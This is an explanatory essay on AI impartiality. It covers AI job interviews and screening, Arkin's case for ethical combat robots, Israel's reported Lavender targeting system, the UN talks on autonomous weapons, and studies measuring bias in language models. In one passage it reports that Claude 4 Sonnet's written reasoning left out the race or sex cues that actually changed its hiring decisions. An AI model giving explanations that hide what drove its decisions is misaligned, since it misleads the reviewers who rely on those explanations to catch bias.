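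Their expectation was reasonable. In a second experiment, people working in the tech industry evaluated the applications. When they could see applicants' names, they scored women substantially lower than men. Hiding the names closed the gap, and so did showing the AI's scores alongside the names. Taking both experiments together, AI raised the share of women among the top tenth of applicants by 160%. But an employer who wanted only to remove the evaluators' bias could have hidden the names instead of using AI.

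The effect on women's willingness to apply has not replicated well. In the 2026 experiment, telling applicants that AI rather than a person would score their recorded interview lowered completion by a statistically insignificant 3 points, and men and women reacted similarly. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers in which participation was about a quarter lower when they learned that AI would do the matching than when they thought a human would or were not told who would.

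Recording the interview put people off most in the 2026 experiment. When the researchers asked applicants only to confirm that they were still interested, 85% did. When they invited applicants to a live interview on Zoom, 68% took part, although this group had only 94 members. Only 40% completed a recorded interview, and many of the best-qualified applicants dropped out. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete one. An employer that uses both recorded interviews and AI scoring may therefore lose women at the interview stage, then favor the women who remain when it scores them.

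A companion survey of 606 people with suitable skills asked each to imagine receiving one of the two invitations. They rated the recorded interview as less fair than the live one (6.6 against 7.8 out of 10) and assumed the employer had invited more people to it. People who held either belief tended to be less willing to take part.

This fits the complaint that automated hiring reduces people to data. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, applicants judge a selection procedure partly by whether it lets them show what they can do and treats them with respect. In a recorded interview, they have nobody to respond to. Anna did reply, and applicants found it less natural than a recruiter but no less fair. About 5% of them ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the system failed in another 7% of interviews. Anna's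 applicants were looking for entry-level work in a country where call centers are a major employer, so American programmers might be less patient with it.

### One error, many rejections

A biased recruiter can harm only the people whose applications reach her desk. If many employers buy the same screening tool, it can turn the same person away from all of them. (Language models that screen CVs can have racial and gender biases of their own.)

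Suppose a qualified woman applies for 20 jobs. At each company a different recruiter screens her CV, and each has a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting her. On average she gets ten wrongful rejections, but if the recruiters' errors are independent, the chance that all 20 reject her is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Now suppose that all 20 companies use the same software with the same settings, and that it wrongly rejects only 5% of qualified people. The average falls from ten wrongful rejections per person to one. But the software rejects the same people at every company, so one qualified applicant in 20 is screened out of all 20 jobs.

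In this example the software is ten times as accurate, but it still shuts out far more people completely. Inconsistency is a fault in each recruiter, but it gives an unlucky applicant another chance. The difference would be smaller in practice, because real recruiters often share prejudices, which makes their decisions less independent, and real employers use different tools and settings. An employer testing the software on its own applicants would not see this difference.

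Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm had discriminated against him on those grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). Many employers use Workday's software to handle applications. Mobley alleges that the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

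In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge found this odd, since the argument seemed to imply that the company was subject to the laws of all 50 states instead.

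The decision allows the case to continue, but Mobley still has to prove that the software discriminated. A hundred rejections are not strong evidence by themselves, because plenty of applicants get that many from human recruiters. A comparison of how the software treated similar applicants of different races and ages would be much stronger evidence.

### What are applicants trying to escape?

In PSG's third group, 78% of the applicants who made a choice picked the AI, but they were choosing only who would ask the questions. In the 2022 experiment, people imagining a job application were choosing who would decide, and 77% wanted a human manager.

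Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* lists three possible reasons applicants chose the AI: it seemed fairer or more objective, its interviews were more standardized, and it was convenient. Jabarian told Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone* that the choice was "not just a convenience issue." The paper itself is more cautious, saying convenience may be a primary reason. Applicants could interview with the AI at any hour, including as soon as the invitation arrived. Among those who applied remotely and went on to start a job, applicants assigned to the AI waited an average of about half a day for the interview, compared with nearly two days for those assigned to a recruiter.

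Applicants were also less likely to choose the AI when it saved them less trouble. Of those who had come to one of the company's offices, 69% chose it, compared with 82% of those who applied remotely. But the two groups were asked differently, which may explain some of the gap. A recruiter put the question to the people in the office, and some of them may have felt awkward about asking for the AI. If remote applicants didn't answer the invitation in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted, which must have made it tempting to carry on with the call.

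The reports of gender discrimination are some evidence that people want to avoid prejudice, as is the finding that women were more willing to apply in 2021 and 2022 when they expected AI to assess them. Evidence that people want to avoid human feelings is much harder to find. If applicants dreaded recruiters' moods, one might expect an interview with Anna to be less stressful, but the two groups reported about the same levels of stress and comfort. Choosing the AI also would not have protected applicants from a moody recruiter, because a recruiter still reviewed the interview and made the decision.

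Most of these applicants therefore probably chose the AI to avoid inconvenience, and some also to avoid prejudice. A company could test this by offering AI interviews only when its recruiters were also free. If far fewer than 78% of applicants then chose the AI, scheduling was the main attraction.

Some may have been escaping their own embarrassment. Applicants who chose the AI had slightly weaker English than those who chose a recruiter (3.14 against 3.37 on a six-point scale) and slightly lower analytical scores. This makes the choice informative to an employer. Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, whose follow-up study Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarizes, used data from the experiment to model what would happen in three situations:

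- If employers ignore the choice, applicants pick whichever interview makes them look better. More of them get jobs, including some who are poor matches, and employers lose.
- If employers use the choice as a clue and applicants don't realize it, employers hire more accurately. Strong applicants gain and weak ones lose.
- If everybody knows that the choice is a clue, employers and strong applicants gain slightly, and weak applicants are still worse off than if the company had assigned interviewers at random.

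These are predictions from a model, and PSG's recruiters could not see which remote applicants had chosen their interviewer. If employers did start to treat the choice as a clue, it would sometimes mislead them. A fluent, capable woman who chose the AI because she expected a recruiter to be prejudiced would look, from her choice alone, like someone trying to hide weak English.

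## Does a machine without anger or fear select targets more humanely?

Soldiers have much better reasons to be angry or afraid than recruiters do, and their mistakes kill people. If taking emotion out of decisions helps anywhere, it ought to help in war. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, came to think so while doing research for the US Army. He wrote in *Ethical Robots in Warfare* that robots could "ultimately" behave more humanely in combat than humans do, and called "ultimately" the key word.

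### Why might a robot hold its fire?

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, gives six reasons to hope that machines could select targets more humanely than soldiers do. The first is that a robot does not need to protect itself. Soldiers who wait to find out whether someone is an enemy may be killed, so they may shoot first. A commander can let a robot wait because he can accept losing it.

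Suppose a car with three people inside speeds toward a checkpoint where two soldiers are on duty. Let *p* be the chance that the car is carrying a bomb, *C* the harm of killing three innocent people, and *S* the harm of letting a bomber reach the checkpoint. Comparing the expected harms gives a threshold, as it does for a doctor deciding whether to refer a patient. Shooting does less harm only when

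*p* > *C*/(*C* + *S*)

If every life counts as 1, then *C* is 3, *S* is 2, and the soldiers should wait unless they are more than 60% sure. If two robots staff the checkpoint instead, and the army would give up 20 robots to save one life, *S* falls to 0.1 and the threshold rises to about 97%.

This is a good argument for using robots, but it has little to do with emotion, since a calm soldier doesn't want to die either. It also doesn't require the robot to make the decision, because a soldier operating it from a safe distance can wait just as long. The threshold also depends on how much the army values the people in the car. If the army counts each of them as a tenth of a soldier, *C* is 0.3 and the robots will shoot at 75%.

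Arkin argues that engineers can build robots without the anger, fear and frustration that cloud soldiers' judgment. He adds that robots need not be prone to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. He thinks this helped cause the USS *Vincennes* to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The crew believed the plane was diving toward them, while the ship's computers showed it climbing.

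His other reasons are that robots could have better sensors, combine information faster, and report soldiers who break the rules. Better sensors and faster processing would help calm soldiers as much as angry ones.

### What did American troops admit?

To show how far soldiers fall short, Arkin relies on a mental health survey of US soldiers and marines in Iraq, which the Army Surgeon General's office published in 2006. He reports these figures from it:

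| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for destroying private property unnecessarily | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

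Of the troops surveyed, 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and more than a third would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it wasn't necessary. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. Troops who had lost a member of their team also reported more violations.

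These figures support the claim that anger endangers civilians, but removing anger might prevent only part of the mistreatment. Suppose half the troops were very angry, and anger doubled their chance of mistreating someone. An overall rate of 10% would then mean about 13% among the angry troops and 7% among the others. If everyone were calm, the overall rate would fall to about 7%, so two thirds of the mistreatment would remain. The real benefit could be smaller, because troops who saw heavy combat were also more likely to mistreat people, and the combat may have made them angry. On the other hand, some troops probably didn't admit what they had done, and the 10% figure did not cover killings.

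Arkin's own list of explanations for war crimes is mixed in the same way. It includes revenge after heavy losses, frustration, and pleasure in killing, but also poor training, weak leadership, pressure to produce a high body count, and unclear orders, which an army could also give a robot.

Arkin expected robots to do better than soldiers, though not perfectly, but said it was too early to tell whether his project would succeed. Engineers still had to turn the laws of war into rules a machine could apply in real time, improve its ability to tell combatants from civilians, and make clear who was responsible for what the machine did. He also wrote that armies should use only robots that could obey the same laws as soldiers, and that a robot must be able to refuse an unethical order.

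### A list of 37,000 people

The best-known recent case involves software that chose names for officers to approve. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham's interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers and shared their accounts with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024). The officers had served in the Gaza war, which began after Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and kidnapped 240 on October 7, 2023. Abraham (2024) reports that the army used a system called Lavender to find suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

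According to the officers, the army gave Lavender data about people it already knew to be militants. The system learned what they had in common, searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for the same features, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Officers set the score at which someone became a target. Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when a target had gone home, where he was easiest to find.

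The army first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found 90% correct, the army let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people.

The Israeli army (IDF) denied much of this in a response to the Guardian. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called the reported system "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that analysts had to verify each target independently, and that commanders had to weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the harm to civilians.

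The denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence division. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), he described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army had first used in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or something built on the same technology, but it could not document when or how widely the army used such tools in Gaza. The figures of 37,000 people and 90% accuracy come only from anonymous officers, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders can't fully check the reports without access to the army's systems.

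### "The machine did it coldly"

One of these officers, whom Abraham calls B., defended the system. In the English version quoted by the Prindle Institute (2024), he said he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier whose friend had died two days before. He said that everyone there, including him, had lost people on October 7, and that the machine "did it coldly" and "that made it easier."

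B.'s first point, about impartiality, has some force. A soldier's grief has no bearing on whether a particular man belongs to Hamas, but it might make the soldier more willing to believe that he does. Lavender would give that man the same score whoever was on duty.

But the army had an alternative to a grieving soldier's hunch. In earlier wars, officers had to establish that a person was a senior militant, find out where he lived, and confirm when he was at home. That process was too slow for tens of thousands of junior suspects, but because it involved several people, it would have limited the effect of one person's grief. It might also have caught some of Lavender's mistakes, which the officers said included marking police officers, civil defense workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone.

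The second point, that coldness made the work easier, is not evidence that the decisions were better. Making a painful decision easier can be good when the decision is unavoidable. If a hospital has too few ventilators, some patient has to go without one, and a triage committee spares a doctor from having to take her own patient off. But a commander can often decide not to bomb a house, and reluctance to kill may lead someone to ask whether the strike is necessary. Another officer, C., said you didn't care if a strike was called off, because the system had thousands more targets waiting.

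The Prindle Institute argues that separating people from the consequences of their actions dulls the conscience. Arkin had made much the same point about drone operators in Nevada who bombed people in Iraq and Afghanistan. He called this "numbed killing" and wrote that people who kill from very far away can pretend they aren't killing anyone, and so feel no regret. He concluded that something had to restrain the technology itself. The same concern applies to Lavender, because an officer who approves names on a list is also far from the people on it.

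B. had not gone completely numb. He said that a strike on a Hamas battalion commander, which the officers knew would kill more than 100 civilians, felt strange to him and crossed a red line, but the strike went ahead.

### How can feelings get into a machine that has none?

B. described the mood at the start of the war as painful and vengeful. Nobody told another officer, D., that revenge was the aim, but he thought the policy on civilian deaths contained "an element of revenge", a phrase that Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also quotes. Lavender could not share this mood, but people who did could influence its results through four kinds of decision:

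| Human decision | What the officers reported | The army's response |
|---|---|---|
| Which examples to train on | Data included civil defense workers and other Hamas government employees | It does not use AI to identify militants |
| How high a score makes a target | Officers lowered the threshold when they ran short of targets | The database is not a list of approved targets |
| How many civilians a strike may kill | 15 or 20 for a junior militant, over 100 for some commanders | Commanders assess each strike and reject excessive harm |
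| How long to check each name | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the target was male | Analysts must verify each target independently |

Someone who worked with Lavender's data scientists objected that they had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. If the training examples include civil defense workers, the system will look for people who communicate like them. An engineer might, out of anger or carelessness, count everyone who works for a Hamas-run ministry as the enemy, and the software would then apply that definition to the whole population.

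B. said that superiors shouted at his team to bring them more targets, and that the team attacked people with lower scores on days without enough high ones. Suppose the 10,000 people with the highest scores include 500 civilians, an error rate of 5%. If officers lower the threshold to add another 10,000 people, of whom 2,500 are civilians, the error rate for the whole list rises to 15% without any change to the software. The reported 90% accuracy therefore applies only to the threshold the army was using when it checked the sample. It also depends on how loosely the checkers defined a militant. A 10% error rate across all 37,000 people on the list would mean 3,700 errors, though the officers did not say how many of the people on the list the army attacked. Human Rights Watch points out that the laws of war presume people to be civilians, and that a suspicion score can reverse that presumption.

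**Civilian deaths.** Officers said that before this war the army had not allowed any civilian deaths in strikes on junior militants. A limit of 20 civilian deaths per strike would allow up to 2,000 in 100 strikes, even if every man Lavender marked was a militant. With a 10% error rate, 10 of the 100 marked men would also be civilians. The limit, which people chose, could therefore matter far more than the software's accuracy. Officers also said the army estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighborhood that had left. If half the neighborhood had left, a house of ten counted as five, even if all ten had stayed. One officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

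At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. B. said that he added nothing but a stamp of approval. Checking that a target was male would catch some mistakes, because neither group's military wing included women, but it would miss every man the system had wrongly marked. Delay caused further errors. In one case, officers learned that a man was at home at eight in the evening, but the air force bombed the building at three in the morning, when he had left and two other families were inside.

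None of this proves that anger determined the numbers. Officers also said the choices were meant to save time, use cheaper bombs and keep up the pace of attacks, and a calm commander could have made them for the same reasons. But all the officers said that October 7 had strongly influenced the rules on civilian deaths. Zach Campbell, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, told +972 Magazine that how an army uses these systems is a matter of "human decisions".

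Settings like these have one advantage over a soldier's temper because a lawyer can read them and a commander can change them for everyone at once. According to the officers, the army later lowered the limit on civilian deaths and, partly because of American pressure, stopped generating large numbers of junior targets to bomb in their homes. A bad setting can affect thousands of houses, while a grieving soldier's mistakes might affect one, but the setting is easier to correct if someone wants to.

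Lavender is a poor test of Arkin's proposal. He wanted a robot that would hold its fire when unsure and refuse unethical orders. By the officers' account, Lavender did neither, and the army lowered its standards when it wanted more targets. His argument about self-protection doesn't apply either, because the intelligence officers worked in an office and were not in danger from the people they targeted.

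### Does compassion protect civilians?

Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that compassion makes soldiers reluctant to kill civilians, and that a robot would lack this restraint. The report gave the example of a dictator who orders an attack on his own people, which soldiers might refuse to carry out but robots would not.

Michael Schmitt, an expert on the laws of war, replied in 2013 that emotions can restrain soldiers but have also led to terrible atrocities. Both happened at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. American soldiers whose company had lost men to mines and booby traps murdered hundreds of villagers. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between some of the soldiers and a group of fleeing villagers and told his crew to open fire on the soldiers if they attacked. A robot without emotions would have felt no desire for revenge, but also no horror. Arkin would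 say that it could have refused to take part and reported the crime, if its designers had managed to program it to do so.

Thompson's outrage was an integral emotion, and like a judge's justified anger, it responded to a real wrong. But armies can't count on finding someone like him. Arkin cites a famous claim that only 15% of American soldiers in a Second World War survey had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had the chance. If the claim is true, most people may be reluctant to kill. Historians have questioned whether the figures came from proper records, and fear may also keep a soldier from firing.

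In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who study the ethics of war, dispute that killing without emotion is more humane, arguing that some of the worst mass killing in history was systematic rather than frenzied. They say that treating people as entries to process makes it easier to devalue them and to stop thinking about what one is doing. The Conversation's *Gaza war* adds that working at a machine's speed creates a sense of urgency that favors attacking over holding back. These arguments persuasively explain how an officer could approve dozens of names a day, but they don't show that a slower army full of grieving soldiers would kill fewer civilians, and nobody has compared the two under similar conditions.

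Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and one of Arkin's main critics, raised a more practical objection. He said that robots lacked the sensors to distinguish civilians reliably, a definition of "civilian" precise enough to program, and the common sense to understand what people are doing. His examples were children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. Better AI may solve the first problem and much of the third, but the definition is harder. One of Abraham's sources asked whether someone who helps Hamas without taking a salary, or who used to belong to it, is a member, and more accurate face recognition would not answer that question.

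Arkin took up the idea of moral emotions himself in 2009, when he and Patrick Ulam designed software in which a number representing guilt rises if an attack does more harm than expected. As the number rises, the robot loses the use of its more destructive weapons. The robot doesn't feel guilty, but the design copies one useful effect of guilt. The software could restrain a robot only after an attack had gone wrong, and the people who set the expected harm would also decide how much killing counts as a mistake.

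### Who answers for a strike?

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that people have a duty not to hand the decision to kill to a machine, even one that follows the laws of war. In his view, taking a life lawfully requires a person to consider whether the killing is justified in the particular case, much as a court must consider a defendant's case before punishing him. Even a perfectly accurate robot would therefore wrong the people it killed, because no person would have made that judgment.

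Arkin's main reply is that if robots could reduce civilian deaths, refusing to use them would sacrifice people they might have saved. In later writing, he therefore opposed a permanent ban on these weapons, though he supported a moratorium until they meet a high standard. In that case, following Asaro's principle would lead to more deaths, just as preferring human judges might lead to more wrong sentences. Under Arkin's design, an operator also accepts responsibility before a mission, so that there is somebody to blame. This would not satisfy Asaro, because accepting responsibility in advance falls short of considering each killing.

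The responsibility problem takes a different form with Lavender, because human officers approved the strikes. But an officer with 20 seconds and no duty to look at the evidence hardly makes a decision. Human Rights Watch warns of automation bias, which can worsen under stress and pressure to produce targets, and says that the people who own, develop and use such tools remain responsible for what the tools do. Responsibility would then extend to the commanders who set the limits and the engineers who chose the training data, even if neither group saw any individual name.

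### Talks on autonomous weapons in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than ten years. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, jointly called for new rules (ICRC, 2026). In September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Guterres then asked the convention's review conference in November to move toward a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026).

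The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to block the negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel among the opponents.

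The conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an agreement, and left open whether it would be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward." The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Even a binding treaty might not cover a system like Lavender. UN guidance defines autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, but Lavender's targets needed an officer's approval. The Red Cross wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Negotiators would have to decide whether an officer's 20-second check that the target is male meets that standard.

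## Are language models themselves impartial?

Many of the AI judges, triage tools and interviewers that people now propose are language models. Paired-case tests, like the ones researchers ran on medical advice, can show whether these models have biases of their own.

### The paired-case test

Suppose a city wants a language model to decide who gets an emergency loan. An auditor takes 1,000 applications and makes two copies of each, one with a woman's name and one with a man's. The model makes the same decision on both copies in 940 pairs. In the other 60, it approves only the woman's copy 45 times and only the man's 15 times. It therefore approves 30 more of the women's copies than the men's, a gap of 3 percentage points.

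To find the margin of error, score each pair +1 if only the woman gets the loan, −1 if only the man does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.03, and the average squared score is 0.06, because 60 of the 1,000 pairs score 1 when squared. Then

standard error = √((0.06 − 0.03²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.0077

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 1.5 to 4.5 points. It excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Pairing makes the test this sensitive. If the auditor had compared 1,000 women with 1,000 different men, and the model had approved about half of them, the interval around the same 3-point gap would have run from −1.4 to 7.4 points, which includes zero.

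The test can still mislead. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same application can get different answers on different runs. If 30 of the 60 changes were random and split evenly, the name changed only the other 30 decisions, all in women's favor. The auditor can check for this by submitting some applications twice without changing the name. Opposite biases can also cancel out. If the model favored women who wanted to open a nursery and men who wanted to open a garage, the changes might split 30 to 30, and the net gap would be zero even though the name had decided 60 loans.

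One test of a model's impartiality changes a detail of a case and compares the model's two answers. It doesn't check whether either answer is right, so a model that refuses everybody passes. It also covers only the details the auditor thought to change, in the setting the auditor chose.

### Men, women and job applicants

*A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025), by Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover, compared more than 43,000 simulated decisions by five models like ChatGPT and Gemini with the answers of about 1,000 people. The decisions included how much to lend a small business owner and whether to trust a babysitter. Both models and humans favored people who seemed competent, honest and kind. Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (2026) reports that the models weighed these qualities more rigidly, almost like separate columns in a spreadsheet.

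Age, religion and sometimes gender also changed the models' decisions when everything else about the person was the same, especially when money was involved. Older people often did better, but sometimes worse. Dover said the models' biases could be "more systematic, more predictable, and sometimes stronger" than those of humans. In terms of the error equation, the models may have had less noise than people but more bias.

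A larger paired test looked at blame. Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, wrote 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator has done something wrong and asks an AI whether it was reasonable. In one, the narrator runs a small beekeeping business with a partner and has spent the money set aside for the bees' winter sugar. Each scenario has a version that begins "I am a man" and another that begins "I am a woman". All ten models blamed men more. The table shows how often five of them put the whole blame on the narrator in conflicts between couples:

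| Model | Male narrator | Female narrator | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 67.9% | 22.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% | 66.6% | 22.3 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 76.7% | 39.3% | 37.4 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 55.7% | 36.7% | 19.0 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 95.7% | 88.2% | 7.5 |

The other five were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and two versions of Qwen. The average gap was 23 points. Women also got more sympathy and more explanations of why they might have acted as they did.

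These scenarios change the partner's sex along with the narrator's, because the man has a girlfriend and the woman has a boyfriend. In the cases that involve physical force, a model might reasonably rate a man hurting a woman as more dangerous, since men are stronger on average. That reasoning is hard to apply to the sugar money. The scenarios about work and public disputes are a cleaner test because only the narrator's sex changes, and there the gap in full blame shrank to about 6 points. Another weakness is that Gemini 3 Pro, one of the models that blamed men more, did the scoring. The study also measured the tone of advice, and a model could scold men more in conversation without giving them longer prison sentences.

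Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models on hiring decisions by giving them real CVs with different names and telling them not to discriminate. The instruction worked in a bare test, where the gaps between Black and white candidates were close to zero. The gaps grew when the researchers added details that a real employer would include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the details for Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same CV. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, went from 2 points to 11.

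Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a gap appeared, the models favored Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the phrases about diversity in Meta's description were the cause, but deleting them made little difference. An employer who had run only the bare test would have concluded that the model was fair.

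### Reasons that leave out the bias

Karvonen and Marks also read the models' reasoning. For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. It justified each decision with ordinary remarks about the candidate's suitability.

This is a problem for hybrid procedures in which the human's main safeguard is to read the model's explanation. The explanation for rejecting a white man would look sensible by itself. A reviewer would have to compare it with the answer for an otherwise identical Black woman to see that something was wrong, and real applicant pools don't include such matches.

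Removing names may not be enough either. When Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership in a college alumni group, some models favored candidates from historically Black colleges such as Howard and Morehouse over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college can suggest more than race, but correcting for race greatly reduced this gap too.

The correction works inside the model, which represents text as long lists of numbers called activations:

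1. Run many made-up cases through the model, some with details that suggest a white person and some with details that suggest a Black person.
2. Average the activations for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction that tracks race.
3. Measure how far each new CV lies along that direction, and move it to the midpoint between the groups.

If white candidates average 6 on this scale and Black candidates average 2, the method sets every CV to 4. The researchers did the same for sex. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. The models' scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could apply it only to open models. An employer who rents a commercial model would have to rely on the developer to apply it.

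### The better lawyer

Lawyers' arguments should have some influence on a judge. Oisin Suttle, a law lecturer at Maynooth University, said in Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable* that without it "there would be no point in letting the parties argue their case." The worry is that the side with the better lawyer wins regardless of the merits of its case.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty set-ups of models from the Claude, Gemini, GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral families then acted as judges. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so over many trials no advocate should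 have had better cases than another. Their measure was

persuadability = |wins of advocate A − wins of advocate B| / (2 × number of trials)

The score is 0 if the two advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the score is 0.25.

Every judge was persuadable to some extent. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the range was 63% to just over 90%. Larger models tended to be less persuadable, but being hard to persuade isn't always a good sign. GPT-5 nano, a small model, was among the least persuadable, apparently because it couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones.

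No human judges took this test, so it can't show that the models are worse than human judges. Human judges respond to good lawyers too, and in cases this close, a better argument may be a good reason to change one's mind. The researchers tried to separate legal substance from presentation by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. These advocates won slightly more often in all eight match-ups, so substance had a small effect.

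The order of the arguments is easier to assess because it has no legal relevance. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order in which the two sides appeared, the winner changed in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58% for GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting, compared with about 50% if winners were chosen by coin toss.

Some of these changes are random, as in the loan example. With no arguments, Gemini gave its usual answer to a case in 92% of runs. Two runs on the same case would therefore disagree 8% to 15% of the time, so chance alone could explain Gemini's 11%. Claude gave its usual answer in 97% of runs, which implies disagreement of 3% to 6%, so the order probably affected its decisions.

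### Victims, reputations and the word "no"

People tend to think better of someone's character once she has become a victim. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested whether language models do the same, using the case of Lucia, a student who lends a classmate her iPad. All five models rated Lucia as more moral and trustworthy when the classmate broke it, although her own conduct was the same. The increase on a nine-point scale was 0.5 for DeepSeek V3.1, 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.9 and 1.4 for two versions of ChatGPT 5, and 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Humans in an earlier experiment raised their ratings by 0.5.

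Reputation mostly affected the models less than it affected people. When an expert witness came from Yale rather than Ohio State, ChatGPT 5, DeepSeek and Gemini changed their likelihood of imposing a death sentence by 0.1 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, while humans changed theirs by 1.5 points. In a discrimination case, the models awarded about 1.6 to 3 times as much when the employer was a prestigious company, and humans awarded 3 times as much. Awarding more against a prestigious company isn't clearly a mistake, since courts sometimes set higher damages to deter richer defendants.

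Liu ran each prompt only ten times, so small differences between models mean little. But courts have to judge who is honest as well as apply legal rules. A model that ignores how sympathetic a defendant is when it applies a rule, as GPT-4o did in the war-crimes appeal, might still favor a victim when asked who seems more honest.

A language model's moral advice can depend on how a question is worded. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave language models and people a series of moral dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed a stronger bias toward inaction than people did. Most of them were also biased toward answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers phrased the question the opposite way. If a bail court's model had this bias, it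 might answer "no" both to "Should we release him?" and to "Should we detain him?", and the clerk who typed the question would unknowingly decide the case.

A model may also have to weigh sources against each other, such as a risk score and a probation officer's opinion. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) adapted the experiments on algorithm aversion for eight models from 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Sonnet. When asked to rate their trust from 1 to 100, the models rated human experts 5 to 31 points higher than algorithms, on average.

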